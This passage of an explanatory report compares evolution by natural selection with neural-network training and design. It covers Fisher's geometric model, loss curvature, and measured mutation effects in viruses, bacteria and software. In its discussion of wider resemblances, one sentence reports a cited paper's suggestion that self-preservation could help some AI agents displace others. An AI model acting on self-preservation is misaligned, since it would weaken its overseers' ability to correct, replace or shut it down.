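# Evolution as an analogy for training and redesigning learned and engineered systems

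## What is being compared when training or design is called evolution?

In evolution by natural selection, populations of living things change because some members leave more descendants than others. Computer scientists and engineers often use it as a model for other processes that improve a system in steps: training neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting large sets of numbers), automatically searching for better network designs, and revising a product from one version to the next. In the usual account, changes arise, most of them do harm, and the few that help persist. How literally to take the comparison depends on what natural selection requires and how far training and design meet those requirements.

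### The conditions for natural selection

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* entry retells one of Charles Darwin's examples. Wolves with longer legs run faster, catch more prey and leave more offspring, which inherit the long legs. Over generations, long legs spread through the population. Many rounds of the same process, each keeping a slight improvement, could turn a light-sensitive patch into an eye.

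The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour.
2. Differences in reproduction: individuals of different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

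While all three conditions hold, the population will change. Later writers have mostly amended the condition on heredity. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, points out that reproductive success itself need not be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height then stops affecting reproductive success. In later versions, Lewontin requires only that offspring resemble their parents in their traits.

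The conditions are otherwise undemanding, so people can apply them outside biology. Lewontin required no particular mechanism of inheritance and no shortage of food or space. One of his cases is a test-tube experiment in which Spiegelman and colleagues mixed RNA, a molecule that carries genetic information, with an enzyme that copies it. Copying errors produced variants. When a chemical that interferes with copying was present, a resistant variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes; without the chemical, both doubled every 1.0 minutes. So the variant had an advantage in only one of the two environments, and the tube contained no organisms. But Lewontin warned that theorists had readily accepted selection on things other than individual organisms with almost no direct evidence.

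Godfrey-Smith adds two points that matter for engineering. First, variation does not have to be random. Selection can act on changes that are already biased in a useful direction, although it may then explain less of the result. Second, culling is only part of natural selection. A disease that kills more individuals of one type than of another changes the mix of types, but the process is incomplete until the survivors reproduce.

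In this report, a mutation is a change to a system that arises without knowledge of whether it will help. A change that a designer or a computer model picks because it looks promising is a chosen change. Selection means keeping or copying variants according to how well they perform. Fitness, the quantity that selection acts on, is reproductive success in biology and a score or reward in computing. A mutation with no measurable effect on fitness is neutral. The current version of a system is the parent, and its mutated copies are the offspring.

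### A model with two weights

Suppose a program has to predict a taxi fare from the length of the ride. It multiplies the distance by one number and adds another:

fare = w₁ × distance + w₂

The adjustable numbers w₁ and w₂ are the model's weights, also called parameters. The examples are three past rides of 1, 2 and 3 kilometres, which cost 5, 7 and 9 euros. The loss is the error score that training is meant to lower, here the average squared difference between the predicted and real fares. With both weights at zero, the program predicts a fare of zero for every ride, and the loss is (25 + 49 + 81) / 3, or about 51.7. With w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, every prediction is right and the loss is zero.

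With only two weights, the loss can be drawn as a surface. If w₁ runs east, w₂ runs north, and the height at each point is the loss there, the surface is a long, narrow valley whose lowest point lies at (2, 3). Turned upside down, the valley becomes a ridge with one peak, and the surface becomes a fitness landscape, which maps every possible version of a system to its fitness. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, makes the same conversion by setting fitness equal to the negative of the loss. In biology, each point on the map would be a genetic variant. Kell and Lurie-Luke (2015), in *The virtue of innovation*, apply the picture to inventions, with incremental innovation as a search close to the current position and disruptive innovation as a search further away.

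Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. It computes how the loss changes with each weight and then moves all the weights a little downhill. In symbols,

w → w − η∇L

where ∇L is the list of slopes, one per weight, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. At (0, 0) the slopes are −30.7 for w₁ and −14 for w₂, so raising either weight lowers the loss, and raising w₁ lowers it faster. With a learning rate of 0.05 the first step takes the weights to about (1.53, 0.70) and the loss to 10.6. The second step brings the loss to 2.4. In practice training usually estimates the slopes from a random sample of the examples at each step, and the method then goes by the name of stochastic gradient descent.

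Mutation and selection can explore the same surface without computing its slope. The search starts again at (0, 0), adds a random number to each weight, and keeps the new version only if its loss is lower. A draw of +0.5 and −0.2 lowers the loss from 51.7 to 39.9, so the offspring replaces the parent. A draw of −0.3 and +0.1 raises the loss to 59.8, so the search discards that offspring.

The architecture of a model is its structure, as opposed to the values of its weights. The fare model's architecture is a straight line with a single input. A third weight for the time of day would change the architecture and add a dimension to the map. Neural networks arrange their weights in layers of simple connected units. Large ones have billions of weights, so nobody can draw their landscapes, but the same definitions apply. Architecture search is automated search over structures. Each point on its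 landscape is a whole design, and the height is typically that design's performance after training.

### Where each condition has a counterpart

| | Living population | Gradient descent on one network | Evolutionary architecture search | Engineering design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation | Individuals differ in their traits | One set of weights changes over time | Many network structures exist side by side | Many designs exist side by side |
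| Heredity | Offspring inherit genes | Each step starts from the previous weights | New structures copy most of an old one | New designs borrow from older models and blueprints |
| Differences in reproduction | Some individuals leave more offspring | No counterpart, because nothing makes copies | High-scoring structures supply more copies | Makers repeat and adapt designs that sell or perform well |
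| Source of changes | Mutation and recombination | A calculation from the loss | Mutation and recombination in the basic version | Mostly choices, with some accidents |

Gradient descent is the poorest fit because it has no population, only a single network that each step overwrites. Its quantities can still be matched with those of evolution. *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) pairs an organism's genes with the weights, its observable traits with the activity of the neurons, and fitness with the negative of the loss. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) uses a general equation for evolutionary change to build a formal link between selection and gradients.

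Arthur accepts that a single entity under modification fails Lewontin's conditions and proposes a wider category, cumulative selection, that does not require populations or reproduction. A system's features must vary randomly, some states must persist longer than others, and each state must persist about as long as the ones just before it. He argues that stochastic gradient descent qualifies because the random sampling of examples makes the weights vary, good weights persist where the slopes near an optimum are small, and a low learning rate keeps each state close to the last. He concedes that the slope of the loss biases the variation, and compares this to selective breeding. But the category is loose enough that a marble in a gently shaken bowl would seem to qualify too, since it moves at random, stays longer near the bottom and never jumps far. Membership shows that a process can accumulate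 improvements, but not that it tries out variants and rejects the bad ones, which gradient descent does not do.

Weight training can meet Lewontin's conditions in full if the engineer stops using the gradient and instead keeps a population of networks, copying the better ones with random changes to their weights. Evolutionary architecture search does the same with network structures. In *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks* (2025), a string of bits encodes each network, as DNA would. The procedure builds each network, scores it by how well it learns a set of true-or-false functions, selects strings according to the scores, and crosses and mutates them to form a new population. This population replaces all but the best few of the old strings, and the procedure repeats.

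Training can also run inside an evolutionary process. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* describes a population of networks that each inherit their starting weights and learning rate, then train by gradient descent for a fixed number of rounds. Performance at the end determines fitness, but offspring do not inherit what the network learned. Here a training run corresponds to a lifetime, and selection across generations corresponds to evolution. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, likewise treat the training of weights as development, the growth of an organism from its genes. By contrast, *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) treats a training run as a single round of selection on a large initial stock of variation.

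Variation and heredity are easy to see in engineering design. For cars, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) lists different engines and bodies as the variation, earlier patents and blueprints as the heredity, and sales and regulation as the source of differential fitness. Kaznatcheev and Kording analyze machine learning research in the same way, treating each year's papers at a major conference as a generation. Researchers reuse components from earlier papers, and some components become more common while others disappear. Kaznatcheev and Kording admit that they cannot yet say what the "genes" are. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, looks at finished models, which developers copy, adapt, use to teach successors or abandon. If models that succeed in use are more likely to be copied, lineages of models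 can satisfy the three conditions. He considers this more plausible for small laboratory populations than for the commercial market, where engineers may change the objective along the way.

In engineering, the difficulty is where the changes come from. Some design changes do seem to be accidents. *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection* (Wasserman, 2025) describes a study of 470 violins in which the gradual lengthening of the sound holes was attributed to small copying errors, with selection in favour of louder instruments. But a researcher who adds a component to a network usually has a reason to expect it to work, and Kaznatcheev and Kording agree that new ideas in their field do not look random. By Godfrey-Smith's standard the process is still selection, but some of the credit for the result belongs to whoever proposed the change.

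### Three claims in one comparison

People who call training or design a form of evolution may have any of three claims in mind:

1. Most random changes to a working system harm it.
2. Blind change plus selection can still build complex function.
3. The products of training will resemble the products of evolution in other ways.

The claim about harm concerns versions close to a working system, however that system came about, so it could hold for a hand-built watch as well as a genome. The system does have to be working already. In the fare model, every change from (2, 3) raises the loss, while many changes from (0, 0) lower it. The type of system matters too. Kaznatcheev and Kording note that a small edit to a program in strict logical form can wreck its behaviour, whereas weights allow behaviour to shift gradually. A count of harmful mutations in bacteria therefore cannot substitute for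 a count in neural networks. The evidence has to come from mutating the system in question and measuring the results, or from an argument about the shape of its landscape.

Arthur works through a simple case of the process by which blind change might build something complex. A combination lock has 23 wheels of 26 letters each, and one target phrase. Spinning all the wheels afresh once a second would take about 10²⁵ years on average, because the expected number of tries is 26²³. If each wheel stays put once it shows the right letter, the expected time falls to about ten minutes when the letters must come right in order from left to right, and to about a minute and a half, by Arthur's formula, when they can come right in any order. Adding searchers can't replace this accumulation of correct letters. A billion searchers, each making a billion independent guesses, could expect to find a phrase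 of only about 12 letters.

The same lock shows that progress is possible even when each change is very unlikely to help. Suppose 22 of the 23 letters are right, and a mutation switches one randomly chosen wheel to a different letter. The mutation does harm in 22 cases out of 23 and helps in only 1 out of 575. Selection can still finish the phrase if it rejects the harmful changes and has enough tries.

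The lock example doesn't show that real landscapes reward partial success in this way. The lock has a single peak, and every correct letter counts immediately. Arthur illustrates the difference with a word puzzle. Turning HEAD into TAIL one letter at a time takes four changes if any intermediate string is allowed. If every intermediate string has to be a real word, his route through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL takes five, and for some pairs of words no route may exist. Evidence for the building claim therefore has to come from searches people have run on the kind of system at issue.

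The claim of wider resemblance goes furthest beyond Lewontin's conditions. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* names self-preservation among the traits that could help some AI agents displace others. Lewontin's conditions imply that a population will change, but not which traits will spread. Natural selection produced eyes, but it also took sight away from fish that live in dark caves. Predicting a trait in a trained system requires knowing what the training score, the developers and the market actually reward, and then checking whether the trait appears. The level of the process also matters, because rivalry over descendants shaped much of what animals do, while a single network under gradient descent has no rivals or descendants. Competition between successive models might come closer to such rivalry, but that would have to be shown for the models concerned.

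## Why should most random changes to a working system make it worse?

In 1930 the statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher explained why mutations do harm by comparing an organism to a microscope. If a microscope is almost in focus and someone shifts, twists or reshapes each lens at random, large changes will almost certainly blur the image. Changes far smaller than the finest adjustment an operator would make have about an even chance of sharpening it. An organism resembles the microscope because it has to match its surroundings in many respects at once. Fisher turned the comparison into a geometric model, which is still a standard reference point for theories of adaptation.

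### Fisher's geometric model

The model represents an organism as a point in n-dimensional space, with one coordinate for each trait, such as body size or beak length. Fitness depends only on the distance from a single optimum. The parent lies at distance d from the optimum. A mutation places the offspring a distance r from the parent in a random direction, and it helps if the offspring is closer to the optimum than the parent.

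Any such step has a part that points towards the optimum, of length u (negative if the step points away), and a sideways part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the offspring's squared distance from the optimum is

(d − u)² + (r² − u²) = d² − 2du + r²

This is less than d² only if u is greater than r²/(2d). A step straight sideways therefore does harm, and any step helps only if it makes enough headway.

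With many traits, headway is scarce, because a random step spreads its length over all n dimensions and only one of them leads to the optimum. On average u is zero, and its typical size is r/√n. For large n the values of u follow a bell curve, so the chance of helping is

P ≈ 1 − Φ(x), with x = r√n / (2d)

Here x is the required headway divided by the typical headway, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Hwang, Park and Krug (2016), in *Genotypic complexity of Fisher's geometric model*, give the result in this form. Some worked values:

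| Step length r | Number of traits n | Distance d | x | Chance of helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 | 5 | about 3 in 10 million |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.5 | 31% |

With 10,000 traits, a distance of 1 and a step of 0.1, the typical headway is 0.001 and the required headway is 0.005, so a mutation helps only if it makes five times the typical headway. Making the step ten times smaller reduces the typical headway tenfold but the required headway a hundredfold, so the chance that a mutation helps returns to 31%. Moving the parent ten times further from the optimum also returns the chance to 31%.

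On a smooth slope, the chance that a random step helps rises towards one half as the step shrinks towards zero, provided the parent is not exactly at the optimum. Harmful changes therefore outnumber helpful ones because of the size of the steps, the number of dimensions they disturb and how close the parent is to its optimum, not because of randomness alone.

The formula applies to steps of a given length, so it does not give an overall share of harmful mutations. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* points out that Fisher did not specify how likely each length is. The distance to the optimum is also usually unknown, as *Analysis and Optimization of Probabilities of Beneficial Mutation and Crossover Recombination* (2025) notes.

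The length of a step can also depend on the number of dimensions. If every trait changes randomly and independently by a typical size σ, the total step has length σ√n, and x becomes σn/(2d). With σ = 0.01 and d = 1, a mutation helps 31% of the time with 100 traits and less than one time in a million with 1,000. According to Hwang and colleagues, assuming a typical change per trait has more empirical support in biology than assuming a fixed total length. It also describes adding random noise of a set size to every weight of a network.

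Some systems do not allow arbitrarily small steps. In a string of letters, the smallest mutation changes one letter, so the change can't be made small enough to restore the even odds. Changes are still more likely to do harm when the system is closer to the optimum. In the combination lock, a random turn of one wheel almost always does harm when only one letter is still wrong. When every letter is wrong, it can't do harm, and it helps 1 time in 25.

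An experiment with bacteria supports the prediction about closeness. *Evolutionary stalling and a limit on the power of natural selection* reports on populations evolved from founders whose protein-making machinery had defects of differing severity. Populations from three of the founders had 5, 10 and 12 mutations specific to that machinery, and those from three others had none. The lower a founder's initial fitness, the more such mutations its descendants had. Because the mutations were found in evolving populations, the counts also reflect which mutations spread.

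### What happens to small improvements

Fisher concluded that complex adaptations must be built from small steps, since only small steps have a fair chance of helping. In 1983, the geneticist Motoo Kimura qualified this by pointing out that even a helpful mutation can be lost by chance. A new mutation starts out in one individual, which may die or fail to reproduce for unrelated reasons. A large advantage can outweigh such accidents, but a mutation with a tiny advantage usually disappears. Hwang and colleagues give the corrected view that mutations of intermediate size contribute most to adaptation.

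As a rough calculation, suppose a helpful mutation's chance of surviving and spreading is proportional to the length of its step. The contribution of steps of a given length is then proportional to x × (1 − Φ(x)), where x is the scaled step length and 1 − Φ(x) is the chance that a step helps. This product is largest at about x = 0.75. With 10,000 traits and a distance of 1 to the optimum, that is a step of 0.015, and 23% of such steps help. Steps of 0.001 help 48% of the time but contribute only about a seventh as much.

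Kimura's correction doesn't apply to a computer search that compares the parent and offspring exactly, because such a search can keep every improvement, however small. If the scores are noisy, the search can lose small improvements because chance differences in the score hide them.

Orr (2000), in *Adaptation and the Cost of Complexity*, asked how fast a population would approach the optimum. The speed depends on the share of mutations that help, the chance that a helpful one survives, and the fitness it adds. For steps of fixed length, typical progress toward the optimum falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of traits. The fitness gain falls at the same rate, and so does the chance of survival, which depends on that gain. Together, these two effects slow adaptation by a factor of n, and the falling share of helpful mutations slows it further. Orr concluded that the rate of adaptation declines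 at least as fast as 1/n, so an organism with a hundred times as many traits would adapt at least a hundred times more slowly. He called this the cost of complexity. He also suggested that an adapting species has an effective number of dimensions, which may differ from the number of traits a biologist could list.

### Slope and curvature

Fisher's model treats every direction alike, but most systems are more sensitive to some changes than to others. In a microscope, the distance between two lenses may need to be exact, while the polish of the tube hardly matters. The argument can also cover such systems if it uses the slope and curvature of performance instead of distance from the optimum.

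Along a single direction with slope g and curvature q, a small change e alters fitness by about

g·e − ½q·e²

The curvature q measures how fast the slope changes, and it is positive where the landscape bends downwards, as it does near a peak. Changes of +e and −e have opposite effects through the slope, which cancel on average, but the curvature lowers the height by qe²/2 in both cases. If e is random with typical size σ, the average of e² is σ², so the curvature lowers the height by σ²q/2 on average.

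With random noise of scale σ on every weight, the costs add up over all directions. In the notation of Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Q is the table of curvatures and tr Q is their sum:

average loss of fitness = (σ²/2) × tr Q

spread = √(σ²‖g‖² + (σ⁴/2) × tr Q²)

The spread is the standard deviation of the effects, which measures how far individual mutations typically fall from the average. Its first term comes from the slope, whose steepness is ‖g‖, and tr Q² is the sum of the squared curvatures. For small steps the slope term dominates, so the spread grows in proportion to σ while the average loss grows with σ². A larger share of offspring therefore falls below the parent as the steps get larger. If all the curvatures are equal, the average loss divided by the spread is Fisher's x.

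In the taxi-fare model, the curvature of the loss is about 11.1 across the narrow valley and 0.24 along its floor, for a total of 11.3. Adding noise of scale 0.1 to both weights therefore raises the loss by 0.057 on average, whatever the parent's weights are. At (0, 0) the slope is steep, and individual mutations change the loss by about 3.4 in either direction. The average increase is tiny by comparison, so about 49% of mutations help. At (2, 3) the slope is zero, so the change in loss comes only from the curvature. The formulas are exact here because the loss is quadratic. For other losses, they are approximate and hold only for small steps.

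Dailey and colleagues measured a similar contrast in Qwen 2.5 7B-Instruct, a language model with seven billion weights. They added 300 random perturbations at each of several sizes and scored the results on 800 puzzles, either small Sudokus or arithmetic problems called Countdown. Before any training on the puzzles, larger perturbations left the average score roughly unchanged and widened the spread of scores about in proportion to their size. After 100 rounds of training, larger perturbations consistently lowered the score, and after 500 rounds the effect was stronger. On Sudoku, with perturbations of the size used in training, the typical offspring scored several standard deviations below the parent, yet training kept improving the parent.

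The pattern before the extra training is what a slope with little net curvature would produce, and the pattern afterward is what curvature near a peak would produce. But a flat average does not prove that the landscape is flat, because upward bends in some directions could cancel downward bends in others. The scores also measured only performance on the puzzles. Before the extra training, the model already worked well as a general language model but was far from its best at Sudoku. So whether a system is close to its optimum depends on which score selection acts on, and a change that does not affect one score may lower another.

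### Why the number of weights can mislead

A network can have a million weights without having a million directions in which changes matter. The effective rank is roughly the number of directions with substantial curvature:

effective rank = (tr Q)² / tr Q²

If all directions are equally curved, the effective rank equals the number of weights. If 100 directions are equally curved and the rest are flat, the effective rank is 100. The fare model has two weights but an effective rank of only 1.04, because nearly all its curvature lies across the valley.

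Suppose two networks each have a million weights, noise of scale 0.01 and an overall steepness of 1. In the first, 100 directions have a curvature of 1 and the rest are flat. The average loss of fitness is 0.005, with a spread of about 0.01, and about 31% of mutations help. In the second, all million directions have a curvature of 1. The average loss is 50, with a spread of about 0.07, and practically no mutation helps. Adding another million flat directions to the first network would not change the share of mutations that help.

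Effective rank also determines how uniform the harm is. Near a peak, where the slope is negligible, the average loss equals the spread multiplied by the square root of half the effective rank. At an effective rank of 10,000, the average loss is about 71 times the spread, so almost all mutations do nearly the same harm. At an effective rank of 1, about a quarter of mutations do less than a tenth of the average harm. No mutation can improve either kind of system at its peak, but the second produces many offspring that are almost as good as the parent.

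Unequal curvature seems to be common. *Optimization and variability can coexist* (2025) finds many "soft modes" in every system it examines, including the mapping from a protein's amino acids to its structure and function. Soft modes are combinations of parameters that can change with little effect on performance. The paper also finds that adding parameters creates more of them. If the same holds for a given neural network, the number of weights will greatly overstate how vulnerable the network is to random change.

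### When the argument weakens

A system far from its optimum has much room to improve and little performance to lose, so there is only weak reason to expect a random change to harm it. An early prototype, a network with random starting weights and an organism in a new environment may all be in this position.

Redundancy weakens the argument even at the optimum. Suppose the fare program stores two copies of w₁ and uses their average. Random errors in the copies partly cancel, and raising one copy while lowering the other by the same amount has no effect. At the optimum, noise of scale 0.1 on each of the three weights raises the loss by 0.033 on average, compared with 0.057 for the original two weights. Redundancy makes the larger model more robust mainly by turning harmful mutations into mild or neutral ones, and does little to create helpful ones.

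The effect of a random change also depends on how a system's parts map onto its functions. Early attempts to evolve computer programs by random mutation and selection failed, which showed that not every working system can be improved this way. In *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability* (1996), Günter Wagner and Lee Altenberg connected this problem with biology. Evolvability is a system's capacity to produce variants that selection can use, and it depends on how changes in the genes or code change what the system does. If every mutation alters every trait, improving one trait nearly always damages others. A modular mapping limits each mutation to one group of related traits, so selection can improve that group without changing the rest.

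Fisher's formula shows when modularity helps. Suppose 10,000 traits are divided into 100 modules of 100 traits each, and the parent is at a distance of 1 from the optimum, divided equally so that each module is 0.1 from its own optimum. A mutation that changes every trait by about 0.001 has a total length of 0.1 and about a 3 in 10 million chance of helping. A mutation that changes only the traits in one module by the same amount each has a total length of 0.01 and a 31% chance of helping. But if a mutation to one module has a total length of 0.1, x is again 5 and the advantage disappears, so the benefit in this example comes from the smaller total length of the mutation.

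Modularity can also help when the shortfall is concentrated in one place. Suppose one module is a distance of 1 from its optimum and the other 99 are already perfect. A mutation of length 0.1 in a randomly chosen module has a 1% chance of hitting the faulty module and, if it does, a 31% chance of helping, so about 0.3% of mutations help overall. That share is about ten thousand times larger than when each mutation disturbs everything.

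There is some evidence that mutations in living things have such restricted effects. Jones's *On the origin of complexity* describes an analysis of yeast, nematode worms and mice in which most mutations affected only a small fraction of the traits. Genes that influenced more traits also had stronger effects on each one. Helpful mutations were rarer in complex organisms, as Fisher argued, but larger gains and better chances of spreading could make up for this. The analysis found that organisms of intermediate complexity adapt fastest, so the rate of adaptation does not decline steadily with n.

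Restricting each mutation to one part doesn't guarantee frequent improvements, however. *Adaptive mutation of biochemical reaction constants* (2007) analyzes a version of Fisher's model in which each mutation affects only one trait. If mutations were small compared with the distance each element had left to improve, about half of them would help. Even if mutations were just large enough to cover the largest possible improvement, a substantial share would still help when the number of elements was very large. Helpful mutations are in fact rare, so by the paper's reasoning, typical mutations must be larger still and overshoot. On this account, step size can make most mutations harmful even without the effects of high dimension.

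### More parameters and evolvability

In machine learning, larger systems seem to be easier to improve, although Orr's result suggests they should be harder. Frank (2026) argues in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability* that more adjustable parameters can make an evolving system better at finding solutions that also work in new conditions. He starts from double descent, a pattern in which a model's error on new examples first falls as the model grows, then rises as it approaches the smallest size at which it can fit its training data exactly, and falls again well beyond that size.

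In very large models, many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well. Frank draws on theories that training tends to find the simple, smooth ones, partly because they occupy larger regions of the space of possible weights. These theories also hold that spare dimensions help a model separate real patterns from noise. Frank treats the circuits through which genes control one another as the biological counterpart of a network's weights. He predicts that yeast will generalize better than bacteria, and multicellular organisms better than single cells.

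This does not refute Orr, because he and Frank count different things. Orr's n is the number of independent traits that must all match an optimum, and his result is about how fast a system approaches that optimum. Frank counts adjustable parameters, many of which can vary without affecting present performance, and he is concerned with performance in environments that selection has not yet tested. Adding parameters could leave the effective rank almost unchanged, so that random changes do no more harm than before, while creating more solutions that happen to work in untested environments. If the new parameters instead add requirements that the system must meet, adaptation should slow down as Orr describes.

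Frank also argues by analogy and reports no new data. Double descent is not guaranteed. *Techniques for mitigating overfitting in machine learning* notes that the position and height of the error peak depend strongly on errors in the training labels, the training method and the model's built-in biases. Part of the theory Frank relies on describes learning by gradients, and selection on random mutations may not favor simple solutions as gradient learning does. His comparison between yeast and bacteria would be one way to test this.

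## How often do random changes do harm when someone counts?

Biologists and computer scientists have counted how many mutations do harm in real systems, because Fisher's model doesn't give that share. They make many copies of a working system, put one random change into each, and compare each copy with the original. The result is a distribution of fitness effects, which shows what share of mutations help, harm or have no measurable effect, and how large the effects are.

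### Viruses

Viruses suit such counts because their genomes are short enough to rebuild with a single letter changed. Virologists chose 48 single-letter changes at random in vesicular stomatitis virus, which infects livestock, then built a mutant for each and measured how well it did in cultured cells. According to *The Fitness Effects of Random Mutations in Single-Stranded DNA and RNA Bacteriophages*, 40% of the mutations were lethal and the rest lowered fitness by 13% on average. The average loss is 48% if a lethal mutation counts as a loss of 100%, but few mutations were close to that average because most either killed the virus or did mild damage.

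The figures were almost the same for tobacco etch virus, an unrelated plant virus, where 41% of mutations were lethal and the rest caused an average loss of 13%. In two viruses that infect bacteria, 20% and 29% of random mutations were lethal, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

A virus with a non-lethal mutation can still fail to grow if the laboratory procedure goes wrong. Visher, Whitefield and colleagues (2016), in *The Mutational Robustness of Influenza A Virus*, built 128 influenza viruses with one changed genetic letter each, and therefore called a mutation lethal only after three separate attempts to produce the virus had failed. They scored the others by growing each one in competition with the unmutated virus.

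*Quantifying the strength of viral fitness trade-offs between hosts* pools 26 studies covering 153 mutations in 20 viruses. Of 457 measured effects, 66.8% were below zero, which the analysis counts as harmful, and the average effect was a fitness loss of about 13%. But most non-lethal effects were close to zero, and measurement error alone would put about half the values below zero if every mutation were exactly neutral. So the 66.8% includes many mutations whose harm nobody could detect individually.

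Population size also affects which mutations count as neutral. *Software Mutational Robustness* (Schulte, Fry and colleagues, 2018) cites a review by the geneticists Adam Eyre-Walker and Peter Keightley for the estimate that about 16% of mutations in fruit flies are effectively neutral, compared with about 30% in hominids, the family that includes humans. These figures leave out mutations that are equivalent to the original. Effective population size, which measures how strongly chance affects inheritance, is around a million in the flies and around ten thousand in hominids. As a rule of thumb, selection can't act on an effect much smaller than one divided by the effective population size. A mutation that lowers fitness by one part in 100,000 is therefore harmful in the flies and effectively neutral in hominids.

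### Bacteria as they adapt

Each of these counts describes a system at one moment. Couce, Limdi and colleagues (2024), in *Changing fitness effects of mutations through long-term bacterial evolution*, studied how the shares change as a population adapts. They used an experiment in which 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* have grown in a low-glucose medium for more than 75,000 generations. They took bacteria from several points in the experiment and inserted a stretch of DNA at random places in their genomes. An insertion usually disables the gene it lands in. More than 100,000 different mutants then competed in the same medium, and the team calculated each one's fitness from how fast its share of the population rose or fell.

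In one population, 6.8% of insertions helped the ancestor. The share fell to 4.3% after 2,000 generations and 3.2% after 15,000, when fitness had risen by about half. The harmful share stayed about the same, at 20.5%, 21.0% and 19.6%. A second population with a different set of helpful mutations gave very similar results. The harmful share probably leaves out some of the worst damage, because mutants that couldn't grow while the team prepared the collection never entered the competition.

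The fall in helpful mutations agrees with Fisher's model, in which improvements become rarer near the optimum. But the model also predicts that harmful mutations become more common, which did not happen. Of the insertions that helped the ancestor, 76.9% had become neutral by generation 2,000, 17.2% had become harmful and only 5.9% still helped. Couce and colleagues suggest that so many became neutral because many of the helpful insertions disabled parts of the same cellular process. Once evolution has shut down a process that the bacteria don't need in the flask, breaking another part of it brings no further gain. New helpful mutations also appeared, most of which would have been neutral in the ancestor.

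Redundancy matters in these bacteria too. In the ancestor, disabling any one of 557 genes was lethal or nearly so. Of those genes, 97 had become dispensable in at least one population by generation 50,000, while 77 others had become essential. Most of the newly dispensable genes were in one population, which had duplicated about 325 genes, and most of those lay in the duplicated stretches. In the other populations, genes more often became essential than dispensable.

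The measured share of helpful mutations also depends on how small an effect the experiment can detect. In a separate experiment on all 12 populations, Couce and colleagues counted an insertion as helpful only if it raised fitness by more than 3%, the smallest effect they could reliably tell from noise. By that standard, 0.9% of insertions helped the ancestor, less than a seventh of the share in the more sensitive experiment.

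The trend reverses when fitness falls. Silander, Tenaillon and Chao (2007), in *Understanding the Evolutionary Fate of Finite Populations*, kept populations of a bacterial virus so small that chance overwhelmed selection and fitness declined. As fitness declined, helpful mutations became much more common, and the decline eventually levelled off.

### Program code

Schulte and colleagues made random changes to 22 programs, including the text-search tool grep, a web server and four short sorting routines. Each mutation copied, deleted or swapped randomly chosen statements in the source code or instructions in the compiled program. The team then ran the program's test suite, a set of inputs with checks on the results. On average, 36.8% of mutants passed every test, and the lowest figure for any program was 21.2%.

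Some obvious explanations don't account for this. The team mutated only code that the tests ran, because a change anywhere else would pass automatically. They also counted source edits that compiled to the same instructions only once. When they translated four sorting routines from several programming languages into machine instructions and tested them thoroughly, about 28% of mutants still passed.

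A change can pass the tests and still do harm, because a test suite samples only a few of the inputs a program may receive and may not check speed, memory use or security. Tests reached only 38% of the code in the off-the-shelf programs on average, and 43.7% of those programs' mutants passed, compared with 26.7% for the sorting routines, whose tests reached all of the code. The choice of tests strongly affected the result for an audio encoder, although Schulte and colleagues conclude that it has no strong influence. With one set of 10 tests, 22% of changes to the encoder's compiled instructions passed, and with another set of 40 tests, 72% did.

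For bubble sort, one of the sorting routines, they also tried a deliberately weak test that required only that the program compile and run without crashing. 84.8% of mutants passed, compared with about a quarter when the test checked the output. So more than half the mutants ran to the end but sorted the numbers wrongly.

The team examined 35 surviving mutants of bubble sort by hand and found that all of them still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal values that never affected the result, and six did extra or redundant work. One of the other seven had lost an optimization, which a speed test might have counted as harm. This supports the claim that many passing mutants are sound, but bubble sort is a very easy program to check.

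Older research on software testing gives a lower figure. Testers plant random errors in programs to see whether their tests catch them, but some of the altered programs, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original. Schulte and colleagues found four earlier papers reporting that about 6% to 10% of mutants were equivalent. The gap between 10% and 36.8% doesn't measure how many passing mutants are faulty, because those papers used different kinds of edits and some of the gap comes from programs that behave differently but still do their job.

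Tolerated changes can also accumulate. Starting from another sorting routine, the team built a population of 100 mutants that passed the tests, then mutated them again for 250 rounds, discarding those that failed. The final programs were 250 edits away from the original and still passed. They had also become more tolerant of further mutations, because a tolerant program is more likely to produce mutants that pass the next round of tests.

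Improvements were much rarer. In each of 11 programs, the team planted five bugs that the existing tests did not detect, then generated 5,000 mutants that passed those tests. Of these 55,000 mutants, 207 (about 0.4%) fixed at least one bug, and together they fixed 12 of the 55 bugs. Most of the fixes changed code elsewhere in the program so that the bug no longer had any effect.

The scarcity of improvements helps to explain why programs can tolerate random edits even though early attempts to evolve them failed. A mutation that leaves the test results unchanged keeps a working program working, but it doesn't guide a search towards one. In 1958, Richard Friedberg of IBM tried to make a computer learn simple tasks by randomly changing the instructions in a short program and favouring instructions that had been present when it succeeded. The method did no better than trying programs at random.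 Friedberg's search had to find a working program, while Schulte and colleagues began with code that people had already written and debugged, and their mutations reused whole statements or instructions from that code.

### Small logic circuits

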